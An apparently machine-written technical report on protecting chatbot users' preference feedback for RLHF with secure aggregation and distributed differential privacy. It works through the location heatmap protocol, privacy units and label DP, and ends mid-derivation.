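# Collecting human feedback with secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy

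## Human feedback, federated learning and the privacy tools

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then uses its scores to train the language model. The judgements may come from hired annotators or from chatbot users, and in both cases they contain information about the people who made them.

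Federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy are techniques for computing useful results from many people's data while limiting what anyone learns about each person. The idea of using them on preference judgements is fairly new.

### What one comparison gives away

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she has to tell her employer that she has bipolar disorder, and it shows her two answers side by side. Answer A advises her to tell the personnel department and ask for regular shifts. Answer B says she can probably keep the diagnosis to herself and suggests waiting. Ana clicks B. Her click is one comparison, meaning one person's judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better. The outcome, B, is the preference label.

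The prompt exposes her diagnosis, and the label further reveals that she leans towards keeping quiet about it at work.

Chatbot companies currently collect the conversation along with such feedback. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI still collects the entire associated conversation with the feedback. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years after such a click, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the ID doesn't change Ana's words, and a conversation that mentions an illness, a job and a town may identify one person even without an email address.

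Labels can be sensitive even when the prompts are harmless. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers, whose ratings of a model's recommendations may expose their strategies, financial objectives and appetite for risk. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier case in which a US Supreme Court nominee's video rental history was published without his consent in the late 1980s. The law that followed still restricts what streaming services may do with viewing data.

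### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers want comparisons because choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people. Next, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the score r(x, y).

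Nobody observes scores directly, so the developer has to infer them from choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only relative scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the reward model scores Ana's chosen answer one point below the other, it gives her choice a probability of 27%, and a training step on her comparison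 changes the two scores to raise that probability.

In the simplest version, the language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists. The list has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. In practice, developers often train all the reward model's parameters, which may number in the billions. These sizes matter because each phone's contribution to training is a list of about the same length.

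The last stage adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from its starting version, because training without this penalty tends to produce responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. A common algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the adjustments in small steps. The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, but annotators differ in values, expertise and attention, so the fitted scores can misrepresent some of them.

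Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same comparisons, so it has the same privacy problem.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that the output of a computation changes little in probability when one unit of data changes. Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes Ana's data and the other does not. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

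Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) bounds how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, Ana's data can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Leaving δ aside, an observer who starts with even odds on whether Ana took part can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.995% sure at ε = 10.

Delta (δ) allows for rare outcomes that break the bound. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of users, because with δ equal to 1/n a company could publish the complete record of one user chosen at random and still satisfy the definition.

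The definition does not specify what a "unit" is. It could be one label, one comparison, or everything Ana contributed, and the same ε means something very different in each case. DP also does not prevent conclusions about people in general. If the results show that most people with a chronic illness prefer answers that advise discretion, an observer can guess that Ana does too, and could have made the same guess even if she had never clicked.

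To achieve DP, an engineer adds random noise in proportion to the computation's sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the result. If the result is a count of votes for answer B and each person has one vote, the sensitivity is 1, and noise from the Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1/ε is enough. The typical error is then about 1/ε votes whether a hundred people voted or a million. If one person may cast 50 votes and the guarantee must cover all of them, the sensitivity is 50 and the noise has to be 50 times as large, so every such system needs a contribution limit.

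Machine learning relies on two properties of DP, composition and post-processing. Composition means that the privacy losses from several computations on the same data accumulate. In the simplest accounting the epsilons and deltas add up, so 100 training rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10. Finer accounting gives smaller totals over many rounds, though the loss still grows. Post-processing means that nothing anyone does to a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the data. A developer who trains a reward model with DP can therefore use its scores to train any number of language models with no further privacy loss for the people who made the comparisons. But if the developer also trains the language model on Ana's raw prompt, the guarantee for the reward model does not cover that use.

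### Who adds the noise

In central DP, a trusted collector gathers everyone's raw data, computes the result and adds noise once. This gives the best accuracy for a given ε. However, NIST, the US standards agency, points out that people must trust the collector, and distrust of the collector is often the reason for wanting DP.

Local DP removes the need for trust by having each person randomise their own report before sending it. The classic example is randomised response, which social scientists devised for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. To report Ana's label, her phone flips a coin. If it lands tails, the phone reports her true choice, and if it lands heads, the phone flips again and reports A or B according to the second coin. The phone therefore reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the scheme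 satisfies DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and Ana can deny any answer the company holds.

The company can still estimate the total. If a fraction p of users prefer B, the expected fraction of B reports is 1/4 + p/2, so doubling the observed fraction and subtracting 1/2 gives an estimate of p. If 6,000 of 10,000 users prefer B, about 5,500 reports should be for B, and the correction gives an estimate of about 6,000.

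The coin flips alone give the estimate a standard deviation of about 87 votes, against 1.3 votes for central DP at the same ε. An error of 87 in 10,000 does little harm. But the local error grows with the square root of the number of people, so it shrinks only slowly as a share of the total and is severe for small groups. Among 100 voters it is nearly 9 votes, while the central error is still 1.3. Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics*, cite this square-root error as a known limit of local DP for sums, which is why they looked for another way to build location heatmaps from people's phones.

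Distributed DP is an alternative in which each device adds only a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to the noise a trusted collector would have added. Suppose the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. Variances of independent noise add up, so 10,000 devices can each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (10,000 × 0.1² = 10²). Accuracy is then close to that of central DP, without a trusted collector.

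A noise share of 0.1 does not protect a voter by itself. If Ana's vote is 0 or 1 and her phone sends 0.93, anyone who sees that number knows how she voted. Distributed DP works only if the server sees the sum and never the separate reports.

### Training on people's phones

Phones can add up changes to a model as well as votes, and federated learning is the standard way to organise this. The developer's server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and returns only an update, a list of numbers giving the change to each parameter. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts again. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. A single training step might use 10,000 phones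 out of 10 million, and the text messages stay on the phones.

Keeping the raw data on the phone does not by itself keep it private, because the phone's updates can reveal it. Many keyboard models have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and a phone's update has a non-zero entry for that parameter only if the user recently typed the word. Anyone who can read one phone's update can therefore list those words. A reward model has a similar leak. In the simple weighted-sum version, the update from Ana's single comparison points from the features of the answer she rejected towards the features of the answer she chose. Someone who has both answers can compute that direction and work out which one she chose. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that averaging on the server does not prevent this, because the server receives every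 update before it averages them.

### Secure aggregation with three phones

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives it the sum and nothing else. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each vote on the same pair of answers, with 0 for A and 1 for B. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, which is called modular reduction, so 102 becomes 2 and −22 becomes 78.

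Each pair of phones agrees on a random number between 0 and 99 that is hidden from the server. Ana and Ben get 37, Ana and Chloe 82, and Ben and Chloe 15. In each pair, one phone adds the number to its vote and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | Vote | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | + 37 + 82 | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | − 37 + 15 | 78 |
| Chloe | 1 | − 82 − 15 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 102, which wraps to 2 |

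Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct total of 2. The server cannot learn Ana's vote from her 20 alone. Had she voted 0 with the same masks, she would have sent 19, and since the masks are uniformly random, 19 and 20 were equally likely under either vote. This holds exactly because of the wrapping. Without it, a very large or very small number would reveal something about the vote. The masking does not limit what anyone contributes, however. If Ana's phone had put in 40 instead of 1, the masks would still have cancelled and the total would have been 41.

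A model update is a long list of numbers, and the phones mask each one in the same way. To avoid exchanging masks as long as the update, each pair of phones derives a short shared secret through a standard key exchange, with the server relaying the messages. Both phones then expand the secret into the same long string of random-looking numbers, which they use as the mask.

Phones sometimes lose their connection. If Ben's number never arrives, the other two add up to 24, which is their true total of 2 plus 22 left over from Ben's masks. To handle this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each phone split its secret key into shares beforehand and distribute them among the other phones. A set number of shares is enough to recover the key, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. When Ben drops out, the remaining phones send the server their shares of his key, and the server reconstructs his masks and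 subtracts the 22.

That repair creates a new privacy risk. Ben's phone may only have been slow, and if his 78 arrives a moment later, the server can add 22, wrap around to 0 and read his vote. To prevent this, each phone also adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that mask too. The other phones will release the shares of a phone's key if it dropped out, or the shares of its second mask if it stayed, but never both, so one mask always remains on each individual number.

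The overhead of these protections is manageable. For 1,024 users and lists of about a million 16-bit numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that their 2017 protocol used 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the lists unprotected. The number of participants was a harder limit, because every phone shared a mask with every other phone, and a thousand phones make 499,500 pairs. A later protocol, SecAgg+, pairs each phone with only a few random neighbours. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, states that this reduces the server's communication and verification work from the order of N² to N log N for N phones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected the change to raise the practical size of one sum from about a thousand phones to tens or even hundreds of thousands.

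### Why the two protections need each other

Secure aggregation hides individual inputs but delivers the exact total, which can reveal them. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had all voted for B, the sum of 3 would have exposed all three votes. If the server runs the protocol once with Ana and once without her, and the other votes stay the same, it can find her vote by subtracting one total from the other. If she is the only person in the group who judged a particular pair of answers, the total for that pair is her label. This last case is a concern for anyone who collects preferences, because most people ask a chatbot their own questions and few will ever judge the same pair.

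DP limits what the total reveals, regardless of who reads it or what else they know, but it does not by itself hide the inputs from the server. Under central DP the operator holds every input in the clear, and under distributed DP each report carries too little noise to protect it on its own. Secure aggregation hides the individual reports from the server, so neither technique can replace the other.

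Google has deployed secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy together. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how phones limit the size of their updates, add noise and pass them through secure aggregation to train Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which words a user wants to select. The formal guarantee was weak, with an ε in the hundreds, although the noise more than halved the model's measured tendency to memorise training examples. The guarantee also assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, one whose operator follows the protocol but studies everything that arrives. The method therefore runs on real phones, but this deployment did not provide a strong guarantee or use preference data.

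The question is whether a developer can collect comparisons with limits and noise applied on the device, receive only sums at the server, and still train a useful reward model without exposing any one person's judgements. The report starts with the heatmap protocol because it is a complete design for data that are also personal and thinly spread. It then covers what to hide and from whom, and whether phones should send gradients, the raw form of the updates that train a reward model, or votes on a shared set of responses. Either way, the system has to limit the influence of the users who give the most feedback, and both the limits and the noise reduce accuracy. Summing can also hide bad feedback and minority preferences. The report ends with deployment, including how to verify what the operator's server does and the alternative of using sealed server hardware.

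## How the location heatmap protocol works

A location heatmap shows how many people are in each part of a city. Public health officials could use one to see where a disease is spreading, but the data behind it include people's home addresses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed a protocol in which a server makes the map from data on many people's phones without receiving any one person's location.

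### What each phone sends

The server divides the map into cells and sends every phone the same list of them. Each phone represents its location as a vector that has a 1 for the cell it is in and a 0 for every other cell. If there are four cells and Ana is in the third, her vector is (0, 0, 1, 0). The sum of the phones' vectors gives the number of people in each cell.

Ana's phone then adds a random whole number to every entry, including the zeros. It reduces each entry modulo m, so the result lies between 0 and m − 1, and submits the vector to secure aggregation. The server receives only the noisy total for each cell.

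The noise has to consist of whole numbers because secure aggregation works with integers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use the discrete Laplace distribution, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. The probability that the total noise Z in a cell equals k is

P(Z = k) = (1 − β) / (1 + β) × β^|k|, where β = e^(−ε/Δ)

and Δ is the sensitivity. Here Δ is 1, because adding or removing Ana changes one cell's total by 1. Each step away from zero multiplies the probability by β, so shifting a total by Δ changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The noisy totals therefore satisfy DP with δ equal to zero.

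At ε = 1, the noise in a cell is exactly zero 46% of the time and has a standard deviation of 1.36 people. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) point out in *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy* that when the sensitivity is 1, no noise that is independent of the data has a smaller mean squared error than this noise at the same ε.

### How the noise shares add up

In the heatmap protocol, every phone adds a small random share of the noise, and the sum of the shares follows the discrete Laplace distribution exactly. *Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (2020) mentions a simple alternative in which one designated phone adds all the noise. But that phone could reveal the noise to the server, and if it lost its connection, the total would have no protection.

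To see how, imagine a biased coin that lands heads with probability β. Flip it until the first tails and count the heads. The count is k with probability (1 − β)β^k, which is the geometric distribution. Now take two independent counts, X and Y, and subtract one from the other. For k ≥ 0, the difference is k whenever Y is some number j and X is k + j, so its probability is

The sum of (1 − β)² β^(k + 2j) over j = 0, 1, 2, … equals (1 − β) / (1 + β) × β^k.

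Negative differences have the same probabilities by symmetry, so X − Y has the discrete Laplace distribution. The remaining step is to divide each of the two counts among the phones.

If the flipping continues until the r-th tails, the number of heads is a sum of r independent geometric counts. The formula for its probabilities also works when r is a fraction, which gives the Pólya distribution, Pólya(r, β). The sum of independent Pólya variables with the same β is also a Pólya variable, and its first parameter is the sum of theirs. If each of S phones independently draws X from Pólya(1/S, β), the sum of the S draws follows Pólya(1, β), which is the geometric distribution. The same holds for Y. Each phone therefore draws one X and one Y for every cell and adds X − Y to that cell's entry, so the noise in the total is discrete Laplace. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the first parameter as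 α = 1/S and the second as β = e^(−ε/Δ).

With 10,000 phones and ε = 1, a phone's share of the noise for a given cell is zero about 99.99% of the time, and on average fewer than one phone adds any noise to that cell. If the list has a few hundred cells, Ana's vector before masking will usually be all zeros except for her single 1.

Harrison and Manurangsi explain why designers favour noise distributions that divide exactly in this way. The total noise has the same distribution however many phones share it, so one privacy proof covers every group size. When phones each add whole-number Gaussian noise, a common choice for gradients, the total is only approximately a whole-number Gaussian.

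### Why modular reduction does not limit contributions

Modular reduction has no effect on the privacy guarantee. Reducing each phone's numbers before adding them gives the same final result as adding first and reducing the total:

(Σ (xᵢ mod m)) mod m = (Σ xᵢ) mod m.

The value the server receives is therefore a function of the noisy total, which already satisfies DP. The reduction is post-processing, so the guarantee holds for any m.

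But a small m can ruin the map. If m is 256 and a cell contains 300 people, the server reads 44. Larger integers avoid this but take more bandwidth. In tests on the New York map, the error stopped falling once the integers had 16 bits (m = 65,536).

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this step "modulo clipping", which is easy to confuse with the clipping that limits contributions. The privacy proof assumes that the absolute values in each phone's vector add up to at most Δ before the phone adds noise. The phone's software enforces this by writing a single 1. If faulty software wrote 40 and added noise meant for a 1, Ana's ε would be 40 instead of 1.

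### Large groups need several shards

Bagdasaryan and colleagues limit each run of secure aggregation to about 10,000 phones, to reduce traffic and make the groups easier to assemble. To cover more people, the server runs the protocol on several separate groups, or shards, and adds the results. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each person is in only one shard.

Using more shards adds noise, because each shard's total includes the full amount of discrete Laplace noise. The variances add, so the sum of k shards has √k times the noise standard deviation of one. At ε = 1, the standard deviation in a cell is 1.36 people with one shard, 4.3 with ten and 13.6 with a hundred. Larger samples still improve the map, because ten times as many phones give each cell about ten times as many people but only 3.2 times as much noise.

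Shard size therefore determines where the protocol falls between local and central DP. If a shard contained a single phone, that phone would have to add all the noise itself, as in local DP. The total noise would match what a trusted collector adds in central DP if one shard could hold everybody.

### Phones that drop out

A phone that loses its connection takes its noise share with it. If 500 of 10,000 phones disappear and each share was 1/10,000 of the required amount, the total has too little noise. The remedy is to make every share slightly larger. For a shard of S phones with an expected dropout rate of at most δ_drop, the first Pólya parameter becomes

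α = 1 / ((1 − δ_drop) × S).

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a dropout rate of 5% as their example, so any 9,500 of the 10,000 phones supply enough noise. Their pseudocode gives the dropout rate as 0.95, which is apparently meant to be the proportion of phones that stay. Using 0.95 as the dropout rate would make the noise almost 4.5 times as large as necessary if no phones dropped out.

Surplus noise does not weaken privacy. If all 10,000 phones stay, the total contains the required discrete Laplace noise plus a little independent noise, and adding independent noise to a private result is post-processing. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) concludes that a designer needs only a lower bound on the number of participants. The loss in accuracy is moderate. On the New York map, making each phone's share of the noise large enough for 8,000 of 10,000 phones to suffice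 raised the error by 15%.

If more phones drop out than planned, secure aggregation should fail and give the server no usable total. Harrison and Manurangsi showed that if the server gets the total anyway, the guarantee weakens from ε to at most ε + ln(1/f) when the sensitivity is 1 and the surviving shares supply a fraction f of the required noise. A few unexpected dropouts therefore weaken the guarantee only to a limited extent. At a planned ε of 1, losing a tenth of the required noise raises ε to at most 1.11, and losing half raises it to at most 1.69.

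### Whom the protocol protects against

The design assumes an honest-but-curious server that cannot change the software on the phones. The attacker can see all the data available to the server and controls some of the phones, but fewer than half of any shard. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that infecting more than that in one metropolitan area would be difficult. The guarantee also assumes the attacker cannot break the cryptography. The threat model does not cover attackers who try to distort the map with false reports.

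Corrupt phones can weaken the privacy of honest ones by revealing the noise they added, which the attacker can then subtract. Because these phones stay connected, they do not trigger the failure that protects against mass dropouts. If 49% of a shard were corrupt and the noise shares allowed for only 5% of phones missing, honest phones would supply 54% of the required noise, and Harrison and Manurangsi's formula would give a bound of 1.62 instead of 1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state informally that the full guarantee holds against any corrupt minority. That is true only if the noise shares allow for the corrupt phones as well as the dropouts.

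The server also learns who took part, since it sees each phone's IP address, which often reveals the city. This affects how to read ε. The definition compares a map that includes Ana with one that leaves her out, and these differ in one total. Someone who knows she took part and wants to find her cell would instead compare maps that place her in different cells, and these differ in two totals. The noisy totals can therefore make one cell up to e^(2ε) times as likely as another, a factor of 7.4 at ε = 1.

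### Choosing the cells

Everything so far works for any fixed list of cells, but a detailed map has too many. The Manhattan map in the tests is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, or 1,048,576 cells. With 10,000 people, there is about one person for every 105 cells, while each cell has noise of 1.36. Merging the cells afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because their noise adds up too. If the server combined the fine grid into 16 large squares, each would contain about 625 people and noise of about 350. If the server had used the 16 squares from the start, the noise in each would have been 1.36.

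The best cell size depends on where people are, which is what the protocol is meant to measure. Each phone could report its location at all ten levels of detail, with a tenth of the privacy budget for each, and the server could then choose the most useful level for each area. But this would use most of the budget on data that the server discards.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues collect locations in rounds instead. The map starts with a few large cells. After each round, the server uses the noisy totals to find the crowded cells and splits each one into quarters. It sends the phones the new list of cells, and each phone taking part in the next round reports the smallest cell that contains its location. The cells form a tree, with each split cell branching into its quarters. The server can make this tree public because it depends only on totals that already satisfy DP.

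The server splits a cell only if its count exceeds twice the standard deviation of the noise that the remaining budget allows, because a smaller count would not stand out from the noise after the split, even if everyone in the cell were in the same quarter. The server also merges cells back into the larger one when their counts are too low. In the pseudocode, the cutoff for merging is a quarter of the splitting threshold. As a result, dense districts end up with small cells, and water and parks with large ones.

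The epsilons of all the rounds have to add up to the total budget. An even division would be wasteful, because early rounds only have to show roughly where people are. The server therefore aims for noise equal to a small fraction of the average count per cell. When there are few cells, each has many people and can tolerate a lot of noise, so the round needs little budget. Once the remainder would not be enough for a further round, the server spends all of it on the current one. The published version of the paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues shows this for a run with 100,000 phones, of which 10% dropped out:

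| Round | Cells | ε spent | Error (× 10⁻¹³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0036 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0143 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0572 | 8.83 |
| 4 | 247 | 0.2205 | 7.68 |
| 5 | 913 | 0.7044 | 7.02 |

In the first round, the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of about 1,200 people. That is tolerable because each quarter of the map contains more than 20,000 people on average. By the last round, the standard deviation falls to about 6 people, in cells that contain roughly 100.

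### How accurate the maps are

The main test compares this adaptive tree with other methods on the Manhattan map, at a total ε of 1. The sample has 10,000 phones. The error is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true population densities. The vector length is the total count of numbers a phone would send if it took part in every round.

| Method | Error, 10,000 phones (× 10⁻¹³) | Vector length | Error, 100,000 phones (× 10⁻¹³) |
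|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 7.75 | 2 | 6.19 |
| Flat grid of the finest cells | 41.40 | 1,048,576 | 21.40 |
| All ten levels at once | 8.81 | 1,398,100 | 7.75 |
| Two rounds with a finer second grid | 9.67 | 460 | 9.89 |
| Adaptive tree | 7.88 | 340 | 6.99 |

With 10,000 phones, the adaptive tree's error is only 1.7% above the error without privacy protection, and each phone sends about 3,000 times fewer numbers than it would for the flat grid. Most of the improvement comes from how the server divides the budget. A version of the tree with an even division and a fixed splitting threshold had an error of 8.81 and a vector length of 43,450. Changing only the division reduced these to 7.95 and 340, and also adapting the threshold reduced the error to 7.88.

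The 1.7% gap comes on top of an error that is already large. The 10,000 sampled phones represent a simulated population of 55 million, so even the map without privacy is rough. If the densities add up to one over the whole map, the typical error in a single fine cell is over 90% of the average density, with or without the noise. With 100,000 phones, the sampling error is smaller and the gap widens to 13%, probably in part because the noise from ten shards adds up.

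All these figures come from simulations on public maps. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took published images of population density in Manhattan, Lagos and the archipelago of Mayotte. They treated the brightness of each pixel as a number of people, gave each simulated person one location, and ran the algorithm on a workstation.

Google has since collected real location statistics from phones by other means. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has computed over 4 million statistics about travel from more than 500 million devices, at ε = 2 per device per week. Each phone limits its own contributions, but the server adds them up in memory without cryptographic masks and then adds the noise centrally. Bian and colleagues decided against cryptographic aggregation because of the load it would put on cheap phones, and they acknowledge that their system does not rigorously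 prevent the operator from inspecting individual reports. Scale is another obstacle. Dividing 500 million phones into shards of 10,000 would produce 50,000 shards, and their combined total would have 224 times the noise of a single shard.

### People with many locations

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give every person the same total weight, however many places they visited. Ana may want to contribute every place she visited in a month, and someone else may have visited far more. Raising the sensitivity to the largest possible number of visits would add enough noise to obscure the map, while accepting only one location per person would distort it.

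Suppose Ana made half her visits to one cell, 30% to a second and 20% to a third. Her phone writes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three entries, which add up to 1. Secure aggregation needs whole numbers, so the phone multiplies the entries by a large constant γ and rounds each one up or down at random. A scaled value of 0.8, for example, becomes 1 with probability 80% and 0 with probability 20%, so rounding doesn't change the value on average.

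Rounding can raise each of a vector's d entries by at most 1, so the sum never exceeds γ + d. The phones set the sensitivity to γ + d when they draw their noise, and the server divides the final totals by γ. After this division, the noise is 1 + d/γ times as large as it would be with a sensitivity of exactly 1. For 1,000 cells, that factor is 1,001 if γ is 1 and 1.1 if γ is 10,000. But a large γ requires larger integers to keep the totals from wrapping around.

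The test used 573,695 check-ins by 2,293 people in Tokyo, on a 64 by 64 grid. The private methods again had a total ε of 1.

| Method | γ | Integer size (bits) | Error (× 10⁻⁷) | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1 | 16 | 1.2 | 5,460 |
| Most visited location only | 1 | 16 | 13.0 | 293 |
| All locations | 1 | 16 | 18.3 | 1,108 |
| All locations | 100 | 16 | 19.2 | 1,523 |
| All locations | 100 | 32 | 16.9 | 1,331 |
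| All locations | 10,000 | 32 | 7.7 | 1,746 |
| All locations | 1,000,000 | 32 | 8.3 | 1,218 |

Using all locations is clearly better than using only the most visited one when γ is 10,000, but worse when γ is 100 or less. At 1,000,000, the totals begin to overflow even 32-bit integers. The best private error is still 6.4 times the error without privacy. This is the only test with several contributions per person, as preference data would have, and its loss of accuracy is far larger than the 1.7% for Manhattan.

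Giving each person equal weight also means that the map shows how people divide their visits between places, rather than how many visits each place received. The average person in the Tokyo data checked in 250 times, so each of those visits counts for 1/250, while a visit by someone who checked in only once counts in full.

### Why location data suit this method

The protocol can also collect a yes-or-no answer with each location. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' example of an infection test, each cell has two entries, one for positive and one for negative results, and the phone puts its 1 in the matching entry. The sensitivity is still 1, and the server can estimate the proportion of positive results in each cell. Preference labels could in principle take the same form, with a pair of chatbot answers as the cell and the choice between them as the test result. Whether this works depends on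 how closely comparisons resemble locations.

Every phone in a city uses the same map, so the server can list all the cells before it collects anything. If each phone had its own list, the third entry could refer to a different cell on each phone, and the sum would be meaningless. Chatbot users write their own prompts and receive their own answers, so someone has to create a shared list for them.

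Locations also have a natural hierarchy. A cell divides exactly into four quarters, and people in neighbouring cells are close together, so a coarse count is useful in itself and shows where to look next. *Differentially Private Heatmaps* (Ghazi, He and colleagues, 2022) relies on distance even more directly. It measures error by how far people on the estimated map would have to move to match the true one, so placing someone a street away counts as a small mistake. It also proves bounds on this error, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues do not attempt. Prompts could be grouped by topic, but people who ask about the same topic may prefer opposite kinds of answers.

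Above all, the method needs many people in each cell. Ghazi and colleagues note that when there are fewer users than roughly the number of cells along one side of the grid, no DP method can bring the total absolute error below a fixed level. Mayfly's accuracy figures exclude entries with fewer than 2,000 contributing devices. The adaptive tree can usually find cells with enough people, because cities are crowded and it can always use a larger square. If Ana's two answers about her diagnosis were a cell, it would contain one person, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.36 would obscure her vote.

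## Deciding what to hide, and from whom

The heatmap protocol only has to protect each person's location. Ana's comparison includes her prompt, the two answers, and her click, and it also reveals that she gave feedback at all. The developer has to choose which of these the DP guarantee covers. That choice determines how D and D′, the two datasets in the definition of DP, differ.

### Four privacy units

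| Privacy unit | How D and D′ differ | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Ana's choice changes from B to A | Her prompt, both responses, and the fact that she judged them |
| One comparison | One record disappears, including its prompt, responses and label | Her other comparisons, and other people's comparisons on the same prompt |
| A prompt with its responses | Every comparison on that prompt disappears | Her other prompts, and the judges' other comparisons |
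| Everything one user gave | All of Ana's records disappear | What other people wrote about her |

Using the prompt as the privacy unit matters when one person writes a prompt and other people judge it. Suppose the developer shows Ana's question to five annotators. Removing one comparison leaves four copies of her words in the data, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per comparison may weaken to ε = 5 for her question. A guarantee for the whole prompt covers all five copies, but it gives little protection to an annotator who also judged 200 other prompts.

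Guarantees for single labels or comparisons weaken in the same way when one person gives many. Zhang and colleagues object that most earlier work on private RLHF protected individual items, although a user typically contributes several. Suppose Ana's phone reports 50 labels using the coin flips described earlier, which give the true answer three times out of four. If she always prefers the more discreet answer, about 37 of the 50 reports will show that preference, compared with about 25 for someone with no preference. She can deny any single report, but together they make her preference clear.

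Protecting everything a user gave avoids this, provided the developer also states the period covered and how it tells users apart. Mayfly's ε of 2 covers one device for one week. By simple addition, a year of weekly reports would bring the total to 104, or 208 for someone with two devices. For feedback from chatbot users, the most meaningful unit is everything one person contributes to a whole training run, but protecting that unit also reduces accuracy the most.

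### When prompts are public

Much of the research on private reward models uses a narrower guarantee called label DP. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, define it by comparing two datasets that differ only in the label of a single sample. They argue that prompts are not sensitive because developers typically take them from a public collection. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption but extend the protection to all of a user's labels.

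Label DP's assumption that only the labels are sensitive is reasonable for a paid annotator when the company wrote the prompts and gives everyone the same 200. The prompts then reveal nothing about her, but her choices between answers about religion or abortion may reveal a lot. Label DP protects those choices, as long as the guarantee covers all her labels together.

Label DP becomes less reasonable when the list of prompts depends on the annotator. If the company sends medical prompts to nurses, or lets people skip prompts that upset them, the set of prompts someone judged reveals something about them. An existing collection of prompts may also not be public. If it consists of questions from chatbot users, label DP protects the annotators but not the people who wrote the questions.

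The assumption fails for users who rate answers to their own questions. A program that published every user's prompt and both responses word for word, but left out the clicks, would reveal Ana's diagnosis and still satisfy label DP with ε = 0, because nothing it published would depend on a label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer personal attributes from people's queries, but their definition does not protect the queries.

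The operator of a cloud chatbot already has Ana's prompt and both answers on its servers, so her click may be the only part her phone can still hide from the operator. Label DP, which protects only the click, is reasonable in that case. But it is the wrong guarantee against people outside the company, who have not seen the prompt and could learn about it from the trained model.

### The gradient of one comparison

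A short calculation shows how a phone's gradient reveals its user's label when the reward model scores responses with a weighted sum of features.

Let x be the features of answer B minus the features of answer A, and let θ be the model's weights. The predicted probability that Ana chooses B is p = σ(θ · x). Let y be 1 if she chooses B and 0 if she chooses A. Training minimises the loss

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

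The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)x. Differentiating the loss therefore gives

−y(1 − p)x + (1 − y)px = (p − y)x.

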